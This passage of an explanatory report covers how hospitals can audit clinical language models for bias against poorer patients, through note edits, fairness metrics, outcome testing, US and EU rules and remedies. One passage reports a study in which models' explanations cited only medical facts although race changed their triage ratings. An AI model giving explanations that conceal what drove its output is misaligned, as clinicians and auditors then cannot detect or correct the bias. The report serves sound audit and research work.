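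*Compared to What?* (2026) tested 919 exam-style cases and found that edits that preserved the meaning changed the answer about as often as switching the patient's gender did, roughly 15 percent of the time. A good test therefore needs two baselines, one from running the same text again and one from rewording it without changing its meaning.

Running the original and edited notes on different hosting services can also affect the results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate 500 emergency cases twice, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed. Yet replacing a patient's first name with another associated with the same gender and race changed 18.5 percent of ratings. Changing only the gender changed 19.2 percent, and removing both name and gender changed 18.0 percent. These rates are oddly similar for such different edits. The edited cases ran on a different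 hosting service from the originals, which may explain much of the change in ratings.

In the same study, bias appeared in the direction of the rating changes but not in their total number. When the researchers switched both gender and name, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0 percent of pairs. They then removed name, age and gender from both versions, which should have left the two texts nearly identical, and the rating still differed in 11.9 percent of pairs. Most of the original changes may therefore have been noise. But in the original pairs, the woman was rated less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and in the pairs without those details the ratio was 1.00. Removing age as well complicates the comparison, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

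*Instability Floors* (2026) gives the mathematics behind this. Suppose a model refers Mr. Ellis to a specialist in 50 percent of runs with a neutral note and 40 percent with a blaming one. Two runs of the neutral note disagree 50 percent of the time and two runs of the blaming note 48 percent, for an average of 49 percent. One run of each disagrees 50 percent of the time. The blaming note has cost him one referral in five, but disagreement has risen by only 1 percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision:

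> expected disagreement − average noise = (difference in probability)²

Here the difference is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. Comparing the two referral rates would show the full gap of 10 points.

### An audit of ten models

Aljohani and colleagues followed many of these steps when they tested ten open models on 352 visits to a children's emergency department. They recorded each model's ESI level for a case, then added one line of context, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services". The prompt listed insurance, housing and similar details as things that should not affect the rating. For each case and added line, they calculated:

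> shift = ESI level with the line − ESI level without it

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive shift means the model rated the child as less urgent. The two error rates are:

> undertriage shift rate = cases with a positive shift ÷ all cases
>
> overtriage shift rate = cases with a negative shift ÷ all cases

These formulas compare the model with itself. If the original rating was too urgent, an "undertriage" shift could be a correction.

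Each model first rated the unedited cases five times. Seven of the ten gave each case the same rating every time. One small medical model was that consistent on only 3.72 percent of cases, so the researchers dropped it from the rest of the audit.

A model that gave consistent ratings in repeat runs could still change them after an edit. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, gave the same ratings in every repeat run but changed its rating 57 percent of the time when the added line concerned money or living conditions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned for triage, was the most stable when these lines were added, changing 5 percent of its ratings.

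Such averages can't show who was harmed, because they combine lines about rich and poor families. The results for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning show why both have to be tested:

| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.18% | 0.57% | 18.75% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.56% | 15.62% | 18.18% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.47% | 1.42% | 19.89% |
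| Uninsured | 14.49% | 5.11% | 19.60% |
| Speaks English | 14.20% | 4.83% | 19.03% |

The model changed its ratings almost equally often for stable and unstable housing, but in opposite directions. A test that added only homelessness would have suggested that the model was cautious with homeless children. It would have missed the 64 children the model rated as less urgent because their housing was stable.

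The model undertriaged one in seven children when a line in the note said they were uninsured, but a line saying the family spoke English had almost exactly the same effect. With 352 cases, one case is 0.28 percentage points, so the results for the two lines differ by one child in each direction. Adding almost any line may make this model rate some children as less urgent, so the figure for uninsured children doesn't show that it undertriaged them because they lacked insurance. A line saying the child had commercial insurance lowered urgency somewhat more often, which is some evidence that the model favored uninsured children over insured ones.

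The fine-tuned model's rate of change ranged from 3.41 percent (12 children) to 4.83 percent (17 children) across racial groups. That difference of five children is too small to show that the model treats any group differently.

A model could pass all these tests by ignoring everything added to the note. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues added facts that should make a case more urgent, known as positive controls. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure, and in 89 percent of cases when they added new confusion. It was therefore still using medical information, although a seizure is an obvious sign of urgency. A harder control for Mr. Ellis would be a line in the same style as the social details, such as "ran out of insulin three days ago".

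The choice of cases also affects the result. On 245 practice cases in the style of the ESI handbook, GPT-OSS-120B changed 28 percent of its ratings when a line about money or living conditions was added, about half its rate on the hospital's cases. The fine-tuned model did well on both sets, but its training data included 245 handbook-style cases. If these were the same ones, its result on them is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. A hospital testing a model should use its own notes, including short and messy ones, which the researchers mostly filtered out.

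### Accuracy and stability

A model can answer most questions correctly and still change its answer when a patient tells the story differently. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, tested this with 300 multiple-choice medical cases. Each case had three versions in different patient voices, with the same correct answer. They used three measures besides accuracy:

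> counterfactual consistency = cases with the same answer in all versions ÷ all cases
>
> correct consistency = cases with the right answer in all versions ÷ all cases
>
> narrative sensitivity error = cases with at least one right and one wrong answer ÷ all cases

Counterfactual consistency alone proves little, because a model that always chose option A would score 100 percent. Narrative sensitivity error counts only cases that the model answered correctly when they were written in one voice and incorrectly when they were written in another.

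The best of the three models, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, was 56 percent accurate, but its results look worse when the three versions of each case are grouped together:

| Result across the three versions | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Always right | 40.33% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 32.00% |
| Always wrong, with the same answer | 17.00% |
| Always wrong, with different answers | 10.67% |

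Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together. With the basic prompt, the medium-sized model was more accurate than the smallest (49 percent against 38) but slightly less consistent (45 percent against 47). A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss the difference in consistency.

The 32 percent doesn't measure bias against poorer patients, because Choudhury and Saha don't report which voices mentioned hardship or whether those voices got worse answers. Some of the changes must come from guessing. A model that guessed at random among four options would get some versions right and others wrong in 56 percent of cases. The three models are small by current standards, so today's best models would probably do much better. No clinician confirmed that the three versions were medically equivalent, so some changes may have been reasonable responses to different facts.

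### Testing a team of models

Hospitals may use several models together, for example one to summarise the chart and another to recommend treatment. Testing each one separately isn't enough, because what the first model leaves out can affect what the second recommends. If the summary omits Mr. Ellis's reasons, the second model can give him poor advice even if it is fair.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which five copies of a model discuss each case. The copies rated each patient independently, read one another's ratings over two rounds and passed them to a final step that made the decision. They tested five open models and four patterns of communication on 120 emergency cases from the Boston database. The versions of each case differed only in the patient's stated race.

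All 20 combinations rated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical white patients. The average difference ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels, equivalent to moving about 2 to 7 patients in 100 by one level. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the triage nurses had, so white patients may have been at a disadvantage.

One case shows how discussion can hide the difference. A man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When the note described him as white, all five copies chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2, and the other two switched from level 3 to level 2 during the discussion. Each discussion ended in full agreement, so someone reading only one of them would not have suspected a problem.

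Hiding the patient's race from the final step barely changed the gap, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Instructing the model to ignore race also barely changed it. Using a version without race for every copy removed the gap by design, with little effect on accuracy.

Wang and colleagues have only weak evidence for their further conclusion that every model has some communication pattern that amplifies its bias. Mistral's racial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 levels across the four patterns before any discussion, when the patterns could not yet have had any effect. Noise of that size could easily produce the apparent amplification. The consistent direction of the gap is much stronger evidence, and it supports testing the whole system by editing the original note and comparing the final decisions.

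### What an edited note can miss

Some edits produce patients or notes that a clinician would never see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would lead to a different answer, and classified some of the results as invalid because they were too dramatic or circular. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases, such as prostate complaints, in which switching the patient's sex would make no medical sense. Social details can also clash. If an experimenter gives Mr. Ellis a high income but leaves in the sentence about the $160 refill, the model may react to the contradiction.

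The format can also be unrealistic. Aljohani's added lines look like database fields, while a real note might mention that a patient "came by bus from the shelter". A written case leaves out much of what a triage nurse would notice, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

Hidden proxies are harder to deal with. If an experimenter deletes the sentence about cost, the word "warehouse" still suggests that Mr. Ellis isn't rich, and a postal code alone changed Gemini's advice in Wong's test. Editing one detail may have little effect because the rest of the note gives the same impression. A hospital should change several clues together to measure the effect of that impression, and also change them one at a time to help show which clue matters most.

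Kusner and colleagues use an invented example to show why leaving out an attribute such as race does not prevent bias. In it, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race.

Asking the model to explain its answers is unlikely to reveal the bias. In part of the experiment on teams, Wang and colleagues had every copy give its reasons. They examined 1,983 explanations from runs in which the Black and white versions of a patient received different urgency levels, and none mentioned race. They gave only medical facts, so a doctor reading them would have found nothing to object to.

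Finally, changing some facts in a note also changes the patient's medical need, so Aljohani and colleagues left recent hospital stays, arrival by ambulance and safety at home out of their main bias averages. When a note mentioned safety concerns at home, the original Qwen2.5-7B rated 33 percent of the children as more urgent, and a good nurse might do the same.

The same is true of Mr. Ellis's insulin. A version of the note in which he takes his full dose describes a man at lower risk, so the model should be allowed to rate the two versions differently. Editing the note can show how much the rating changes, but judging whether that change is the right size requires evidence about what happens to patients who ration insulin.

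## Testing a model against patient outcomes, and who must do it

Suppose a model puts Mr. Ellis's risk of a hospital stay next year at 30 percent when his note mentions that he rations insulin, and at 18 percent when it doesn't. To find out which figure is more accurate, a hospital has to run the model on the records of many patients and compare its predictions with what happened to them.

A model can also give the same answer to every version of a note and still be wrong about a whole group of patients. For example, the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied never received patients' race, so editing race could not have exposed its bias.

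Testing a model against patient outcomes can show that it makes more mistakes about one group, but not which part of the record causes them. The emergency triage study by Jarrett and colleagues partly combined outcome testing with edits to the record, by adding labels to the summaries of patients already known to have deteriorated.

### Comparing errors between groups

A model is calibrated by group if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs within each group. When it predicts a 50 percent risk, about half of those patients should have the outcome, whether they are rich or poor.

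Many hospitals use a cutoff and flag everyone above it. They can then calculate:

> missed-case rate = patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag ÷ all patients with the outcome
>
> false-alarm rate = patients without the outcome whom the model flagged ÷ all patients without the outcome

A model satisfies **equal opportunity** if its missed-case rate is the same in every group, so it is equally likely to flag rich and poor patients who will need help.

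In this invented example, the model gives every patient either a 10 or a 50 percent risk of a hospital stay, and the hospital flags those at 50 percent:

| | Commercial insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Hospital stays among them | 100 | 250 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Hospital stays among them | 80 | 50 |
| Missed-case rate | 80 ÷ 180 = 44% | 50 ÷ 300 = 17% |
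| False-alarm rate | 100 ÷ 820 = 12% | 250 ÷ 700 = 36% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but fails equal opportunity by a wide margin. A larger share of the Medicaid patients are at high risk, so a larger share of their hospital stays occur among patients above the cutoff.

The hospital could equalize the missed-case rates by also flagging a random 500 of the 800 commercially insured patients at 10 percent risk. That would catch about 50 more stays and lower the group's missed-case rate to 17 percent. But only 150 of the group's 700 flagged patients (21 percent) would then have a hospital stay, compared with half of the flagged Medicaid patients. Nurses would spend much of their time calling people who didn't need help.

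This conflict follows from the definitions. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 18 and 30 percent, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have it. In any group:

> false-alarm rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − missed-case rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same missed-case rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ unless the model raises no false alarms, which is unrealistic for predicting hospital stays. A developer therefore has to choose which of these measures to equalize.

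The choice should depend on what the hospital does with the flag. If flagged patients get a call from a nurse, missed cases matter most, and the commercially insured patients in the table do worse. If the same counts came from a no-show model and the clinic double-booked flagged patients, false alarms would matter most, and the Medicaid patients would do worse. Calibration matters most when a doctor uses the percentage, for example to decide whether a drug is worth its side effects.

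A hospital could also achieve equal opportunity by making the model worse. If the model flagged fewer high-risk Medicaid patients, it could miss 44 percent of cases in both groups, which would help nobody. An audit should therefore report each group's miss rate as well as the gap between the two.

Base rates also differ between groups in real data. In the passages used in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, 72.2 percent of those about patients aged 26 to 50 were stigmatizing, compared with 55.1 percent of those about patients over 75. One of the study's fairness measures was the gap in F1 between groups, and F1 depends on the base rate. A detector that caught 90 percent of stigmatizing passages and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others in both age groups would score about 0.93 for the younger patients and 0.91 for the older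 ones. A small gap in F1 is therefore weak evidence that a detector makes more errors about one group.

Missed-case rates are also imprecise for groups in which few patients had the outcome, which may be true of some groups even in a large hospital. If 30 uninsured patients had a hospital stay and the model missed 6 of them, the observed rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 39 percent. The hospital might have to combine several years of data or work with other hospitals.

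### Grouping patients without knowing their income

Hospitals rarely record income, so they need a proxy for it, and every proxy puts some patients in the wrong group.

Insurance type is the easiest to use because billing staff already record it. Most people on Medicaid have low incomes, but the program doesn't cover many other low-income people. Mr. Ellis has insurance through his employer, so he would be in the same group as the warehouse's chief executive. Most Americans over 65 have Medicare whatever their income. Younger people can gain or lose Medicaid from one year to the next, so the audit should use the insurance each patient had when the model made its prediction.

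An area deprivation index scores neighborhoods on measures such as income, education and housing. It covers almost everyone with an address, but it describes the area rather than the patient, and homeless patients may have no usable address.

Putting patients in the wrong group usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a model misses 40 percent of cases among poor patients and 20 percent among everyone else, but the audit groups patients by whether they live in a deprived area. If poor patients account for 60 percent of the cases in deprived areas and 20 percent of those elsewhere, the audit will find missed-case rates of 32 and 24 percent, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 20.

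Barriers extracted from notes are more relevant here, since they can identify someone with a job and insurance who still can't afford his insulin. But they depend on someone having asked. If Mr. Ellis's file contains only the bare note, he is placed in the group without barriers. Patients who visit often also have more chances to mention a barrier, so the group with recorded barriers may be sicker for that reason alone. And if the extractor and the model both misread the same unusual phrasing, the audit will miss the patients it is most meant to find.

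A hospital could check its proxies for poverty by asking a few hundred randomly chosen patients about money, work and transport. The answers would show how many poor patients each proxy misses, and the hospital could then estimate how much smaller the proxy makes the gap look.

### Choosing an outcome

The audit also needs an outcome that hardship has not distorted, or a biased model can pass.

Suppose 100 Medicaid patients and 100 commercially insured patients have the same illness. Doctors have diagnosed 60 of the first group and 90 of the second. The model flags 80 percent of the diagnosed patients in both groups, so the recorded missed-case rate is 20 percent in each and the model appears to satisfy equal opportunity. But it flags only 10 percent of the undiagnosed patients in each group, so its true missed-case rate is 48 percent for Medicaid patients and 27 percent for commercially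 insured patients. The model correctly flags five undiagnosed patients in total, but the audit counts them as false alarms.

Better outcomes depend less on whether a patient could get to a doctor or what the doctor thought of him:

| Outcome | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Public records include people who never saw a doctor | Rare, and affected by later care |
| Laboratory value, such as HbA1c | Measures illness directly | Available only for patients who had the test |
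| Intensive care or emergency surgery soon after a visit | Quick to observe and hard to overlook | May miss patients who went to another hospital |

None of these is perfect. Deaths can also mislead, because poorer patients may die of illnesses that good care would have cured, even if the model judged their initial risk correctly. The most convincing check would be to offer the same test to a random sample of patients, whatever their score and however often they attend. For a diabetes model, the hospital could post home HbA1c kits and help patients who find them hard to use. Some patients would still not respond, and they might be the ones with the least time or money.

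Treatment advice is harder to check. If a model recommends a specialist and the doctor decides against it, the outcome shows only what happened without the specialist. Clinicians can judge whether the advice was sound, but they should see the full record, including the patient's reasons for missing care, and should not know which advice came from the model. Otherwise they may repeat the judgments that biased the original notes.

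Few audits meet these standards. Researchers have tested Epic's no-show score and the cost algorithm on real patients, but both of these deployed models use structured data. Comparable audits of deployed models that use patient notes are hard to find, so the evidence that such models harm poorer patients comes mainly from experiments.

### The removal test

Once a hospital finds that a model makes more errors about poorer patients, it can test whether certain passages in the notes cause the extra errors. In a removal test, the hospital deletes one kind of passage from every patient's notes and measures how the errors change in each group.

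The hospital can rerun the existing model on the shortened notes, which is quick and works even for a commercial LLM that the hospital can't retrain. But the gaps in the text may affect the model's output, as well as the missing information. The hospital can also train a new model on the shortened notes, as Liu and colleagues did in *Echoes of Biases*. This shows how well a model can perform without the passages, but the new model may learn to rely on a substitute, such as the number of no-shows in the appointment field.

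Testers should remove hostile wording, bare records of missed care and patients' reasons separately, because their effects may differ. In the invented example, the model missed 50 of the 300 hospital stays among Medicaid patients. If it missed 35 without the hostile wording and 65 without the reasons, the hostile wording was apparently making it underestimate some patients' risk, while the reasons were helping it. Removing all three kinds of text at once might have left the total unchanged, because these effects could offset each other.

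The hospital should flag the same number of patients in each run. Otherwise, a deletion that simply raises everyone's score will seem to fix the missed cases, even though it also increases false alarms.

How individual patients' results change also matters. The fall from 50 missed cases to 35 could mean the model found 20 new cases and missed 5 it had previously found, which would be fairly strong evidence of an improvement. It could also mean the model found 45 new cases and missed 30 it had previously found, which could easily be chance. The hospital can measure this instability by deleting an equal amount of unrelated text and, if it is training new models, repeating the training several times.

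As with edited notes, deleting one clue may have no effect because others remain, so the hospital should also test the model with both the no-show count and the word "noncompliant" removed.

### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes these tests can still get worse later. The vendor may update it, the hospital may start using AI scribes that write longer notes than the model was trained on, or a new employer in town may change the mix of patients. So the hospital has to repeat the comparison regularly. For each prediction, it should keep a record of the model version, the text the model received, the model's output and what the clinician did next.

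Some warning signs appear quickly, such as a sudden fall in the share of Medicaid patients the model flags or a rise in how often doctors overrule it. Hospital stays and deaths take longer to accumulate, and they also depend on the help patients get after a high score. If a hospital can't call every high-risk patient, it can choose at random among patients with similar scores, as MetroHealth did with its no-show calls. It can then see what happens without the help by following the patients it didn't call.

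Records of overruled decisions can show how often clinicians disagree with a model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on federal AI rules, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84 percent. If the clinicians overturned none of the approvals, they reversed about 58 percent of the cases the AI had not approved. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. These figures measure agreement with reviewers rather than patients' health, and because they are totals, they don't show whether poorer patients were more likely to need a reversal.

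### What US law requires

The main federal rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) prohibits hospitals from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply with these last two duties by May 1, 2025.

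The rule prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not by income, insurance type or housing. Mr. Ellis's diabetes may count as a disability, so a hospital could break the rule if its model led to worse care for him because he has diabetes. The rule does not directly protect him if the model leads to worse care because he can't afford $160. Poverty could still matter indirectly if harm to poorer patients fell more heavily on one racial group, but it is harder to say whether an unintended gap of that kind is illegal.

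The definition of a tool covers any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions, including an LLM that recommends treatment and a paper scoring chart. Software that double-books patients may fall outside it, because scheduling is arguably not a clinical decision. But the general ban on discrimination would still apply, since it covers all of a hospital's operations.

How the duty to identify tools applies to free text is less clear. Almost every note gives the patient's age and sex, so a natural reading of the duty would cover nearly all models that use notes. A hospital could argue that a sentence is not an input that "measures" age. A model that uses only postal codes and past no-shows may fall outside the duty, even though both can stand in for race.

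The rule also doesn't specify how hospitals should test their tools. It sets no maximum gap in missed-case rates and doesn't require hospitals to compare predictions with outcomes or publish the results. If the government finds discrimination, however, it can require a hospital to help people who were wrongly left out of a program, which could include patients whom a biased score kept out of care management.

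The duties remain in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions still apply.

Federal rules on transparency are about to become much weaker. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, training data, known risks and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, lists the use of social determinants of health data among the required items. A hospital can therefore find out whether a tool uses information about patients' living conditions, but the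 rule doesn't require the tool to work equally well for poorer patients.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes these requirements. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so the old requirements apply until then. The original proposal from ONC, the federal health IT office, was *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still removes the AI transparency requirements.

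ONC argued that clinicians rarely looked at the information and that the work of providing it discouraged investment. It also considers algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely looked at the information, but, as Nonalgorithmic notes, it was mainly useful to the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, Section 1557 may be the main federal protection left, and it doesn't cover income.

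Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses, a checklist to use before buying a tool, and a tiered approach for small and safety-net hospitals. The tiered approach matters because hospitals that serve many poor patients may have the least money for audits. Runquist focuses on race, so a hospital concerned about poverty would need to add insurance type or another proxy to the checklist.

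State law does not reliably fill the gap. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, drops that duty and applies only to automated technology used in "consequential decisions". ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the law also drops annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure of AI use and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its records could help someone investigate a biased model, but requiring records is much weaker than requiring a hospital to look for bias.

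### The EU's delayed requirements

The EU AI Act goes further, but its main requirements for medical AI do not apply yet. Developers of AI that it classes as high-risk will have to manage risks, document their systems and examine their data for possible bias. An amending regulation postponed these duties. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

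The EU AI Act now has two dates for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that affect access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a compliance company's guide, puts medical devices in the second group. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so a triage model might face the earlier date, though many such models may also count as medical devices.

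The same amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help developers compare errors by ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The law doesn't treat income that way, so the main obstacle to comparing richer and poorer patients is still that hospitals rarely record income.

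## What reduces the harm

An audit can show that a model gives poorer patients worse advice, but it doesn't correct the problem. A hospital can change what clinicians write, what text and instructions the model receives, how developers train it, or what staff do with its output. Better notes help both the people and the models that use them later, but busy clinicians have to change their habits to write them.

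### Asking for the reason

The most useful change is to record the reason next to the behaviour, as the first note on Mr. Ellis does. That takes one more sentence, but the clinician has to know the reason first. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, give the example of a patient whose diabetes gets worse because he can't afford his insulin. A doctor who never asks why will probably raise the dose and record only that. The note will look reasonable, but no later remedy can recover the cost problem from it.

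To find such cases, the researchers had patients at US veterans' clinics carry audio recorders into 4,496 visits. Clinicians asked about only 55 percent of the signs, such as missed refills or rising blood sugar, that something was interfering with care.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tested whether software could prompt clinicians to ask what made patients' care difficult. Before 452 visits at two Chicago health centers, patients filled in a questionnaire about these difficulties. For 177 visits chosen at random, their answers appeared in a box in the clinician's note, along with warning signs from the record such as missed appointments. Clinicians asked about 59.4 percent of the warning signs with the box and 50.2 percent without it. Their care plans addressed 57.7 percent of the barriers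 to care with the box and 50.1 percent without it.

These gains are modest for a system that needs extra staff, since 95 percent of the patients had help with the questionnaire. Clinicians were also much less likely to ask about a problem when the patient ticked it on the form than when the patient mentioned it aloud.

### Changing the wording of notes

Some stigmatizing wording comes from the record software. UNC School of Medicine's *Tip Sheet Language and OUD* (2023), a guide to writing about opioid use disorder, reports that just over a third of the stigmatizing language its reviewers found was in system-generated text such as diagnosis codes and menu options. A hospital can change a menu once and improve every note that uses it. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* describes a large public health system that is replacing "substance abuse" with "substance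 misuse" in its templates and screening forms.

Such swaps don't supply a reason that the note leaves out. A better template would open a second field whenever a clinician selects "missed doses", with options for cost, side effects and "not asked". This adds a click, and some clinicians will pick whichever option is quickest.

Clinicians may also write more carefully if patients can read their notes. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared 876 notes from three German psychiatric clinics, written before or after patients got access. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (present), the average rating for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and for stigmatizing language from 1.32 to 1.10. Clinicians said the new way of writing took more time.

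The study had no comparison group. Its later notes also came from a patient portal, where clinicians could post a version adapted for the patient. The internal notes, which a hospital's model would read, may have changed less.

Open notes can also make doctors leave things out. In a US survey cited in *Generative Language Models and Open Notes*, 22 percent of physicians thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians. If a doctor doesn't record missed insulin doses for fear of offending the patient, the next doctor and the model will both lack important information.

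The evidence for training clinicians is even weaker. Joiner, Agapiou and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Stigma-Free Language in Type 2 Diabetes Care Among Primary Care Clinicians*, showed 12 clinicians a 13-minute video on stigmatizing language, then had them review a recording of their own consultation with an actor. Nine others watched a general video on communication. Attitudes to avoiding stigmatizing language improved by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Intentions to avoid it did not differ significantly between the groups, and nobody checked what the clinicians wrote afterwards.

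Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Shape Care*, found that first-year medical students got better at spotting biased wording after a one-hour workshop, but they didn't examine the notes the students later wrote. Students may lose the habit once they work on the wards. *Beyond Words* mentions a similar workshop after which several students noticed that their clinical supervisors expected something different from what they had been taught.

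### Deleting or rewriting text before the model reads it

A hospital can filter its notes if it can't change them. In *Echoes of Biases*, deleting stigmatizing words nearly closed the racial gap in first-day predictions of death, but the model also identified fewer of the patients who died.

Deleting text could be dangerous for Mr. Ellis. If a filter removes "Noncompliant with insulin again" from the blaming note, the model is left with an HbA1c of 9.6 percent and a prescription for the full dose, which would wrongly suggest that he needs a higher dose. A filter that targets doubt would also delete "claims he 'can't afford' it", the note's only mention of cost.

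Rewriting a note should avoid this by changing the tone and keeping the facts. Huang and colleagues tested rewriting on the stigmatizing notes from their main experiment. For each condition, they used the model whose treatment choices those notes had affected most. They gave it definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and told it to rewrite the note neutrally, keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. The same model then chose a treatment from its rewritten note. They also tried leaving the note unchanged and letting the model reason for longer.

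Longer reasoning reduced the effect more than rewriting did, but neither removed it. With longer reasoning, more stigmatizing phrases still led to less treatment, and it barely helped Gemini on the most heavily edited cirrhosis notes. Neither method much improved the models' stated attitudes to the patient. The results appear in a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much better longer reasoning was.

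Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even though it influences them. They may be right, but the test could account for part of the failure. The stigmatizing notes also left out some facts, such as why a patient missed an appointment, and a model that isn't allowed to add information can't restore them. At best, it can change "no-showed" to "did not attend". Asking clinicians to rewrite the same notes under the same rules could show how much of the gap any rewriting can close.

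The instructions also classed unnecessary social and economic details as maligning. A model following these instructions might therefore delete useful clues, such as the request for a bus token in the sickle cell note.

Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite its own notes because they think hospitals are unlikely to run a second model just for this. That seems too pessimistic, since small fine-tuned detectors already find stigmatizing wording fairly accurately, and a hospital could use one to mark passages. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (2025) describes a planned system to find and replace such language in home-care notes. The tool would probably do most good if nurses saw its suggestions while writing, because they could then add the missing reason.

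### Telling the model to ignore money

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Wong told the models to ignore the patient's job, insurance and address when assessing urgency, and to base urgency on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. The table shows the gaps in emergency referral rates for the patient with the two-week headache.

| Model | Detail varied | Gap without the instruction (points) | Gap with it (points) |
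|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Postal code | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Stated circumstances | 50 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stated circumstances | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Stated circumstances | 13 | 7 |

The instruction closed the gap completely for Claude, but it did two things at once, and testing them separately would show which one was responsible. A model that assumes the worst plausible cause will probably send nearly everyone with this headache to the emergency department, which would remove any gap. That may be the right advice for this headache, but for milder symptoms the same instruction could send many people to the emergency department unnecessarily.

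Gemini's postal-code gap narrowed in five of the six pairs but widened in the Bay Area. Wong takes this as a warning that a prompt may work in one case and fail in another. The widening could also be chance, because with 150 replies per postal code, the gap in a single pair can move by several points. Even the overall fall from 11.4 to 5.8 points is only borderline evidence that the instruction helped, assuming Wong ran about as many tests with it as without it. The fall in Gemini's response to stated circumstances is more convincing evidence.

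An instruction may also not work. Aljohani and colleagues told all their models to ignore insurance, housing and similar details, but some still often changed their ratings when such a detail was added.

A model that plans treatment also shouldn't be told to "ignore insurance." It would be better for the model to rate urgency from the medical facts, including how much insulin Mr. Ellis actually takes, and then use the barriers he faces to choose a plan he can follow. The prompt should require it to state any assumption about what he can afford.

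### Changing what the model learns

Developers can sometimes remove the source of a bias by changing the label a model is trained to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced total costs with active chronic conditions, the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores nearly doubled. The model still used the same kind of data, so the main work is agreeing on a better label and collecting it. A clinic could likewise predict who will accept a ride or an evening appointment instead of who will miss a visit, but it would first have to offer these to enough patients to train the model.

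If no better label exists, developers can try to correct for the illness that nobody recorded:

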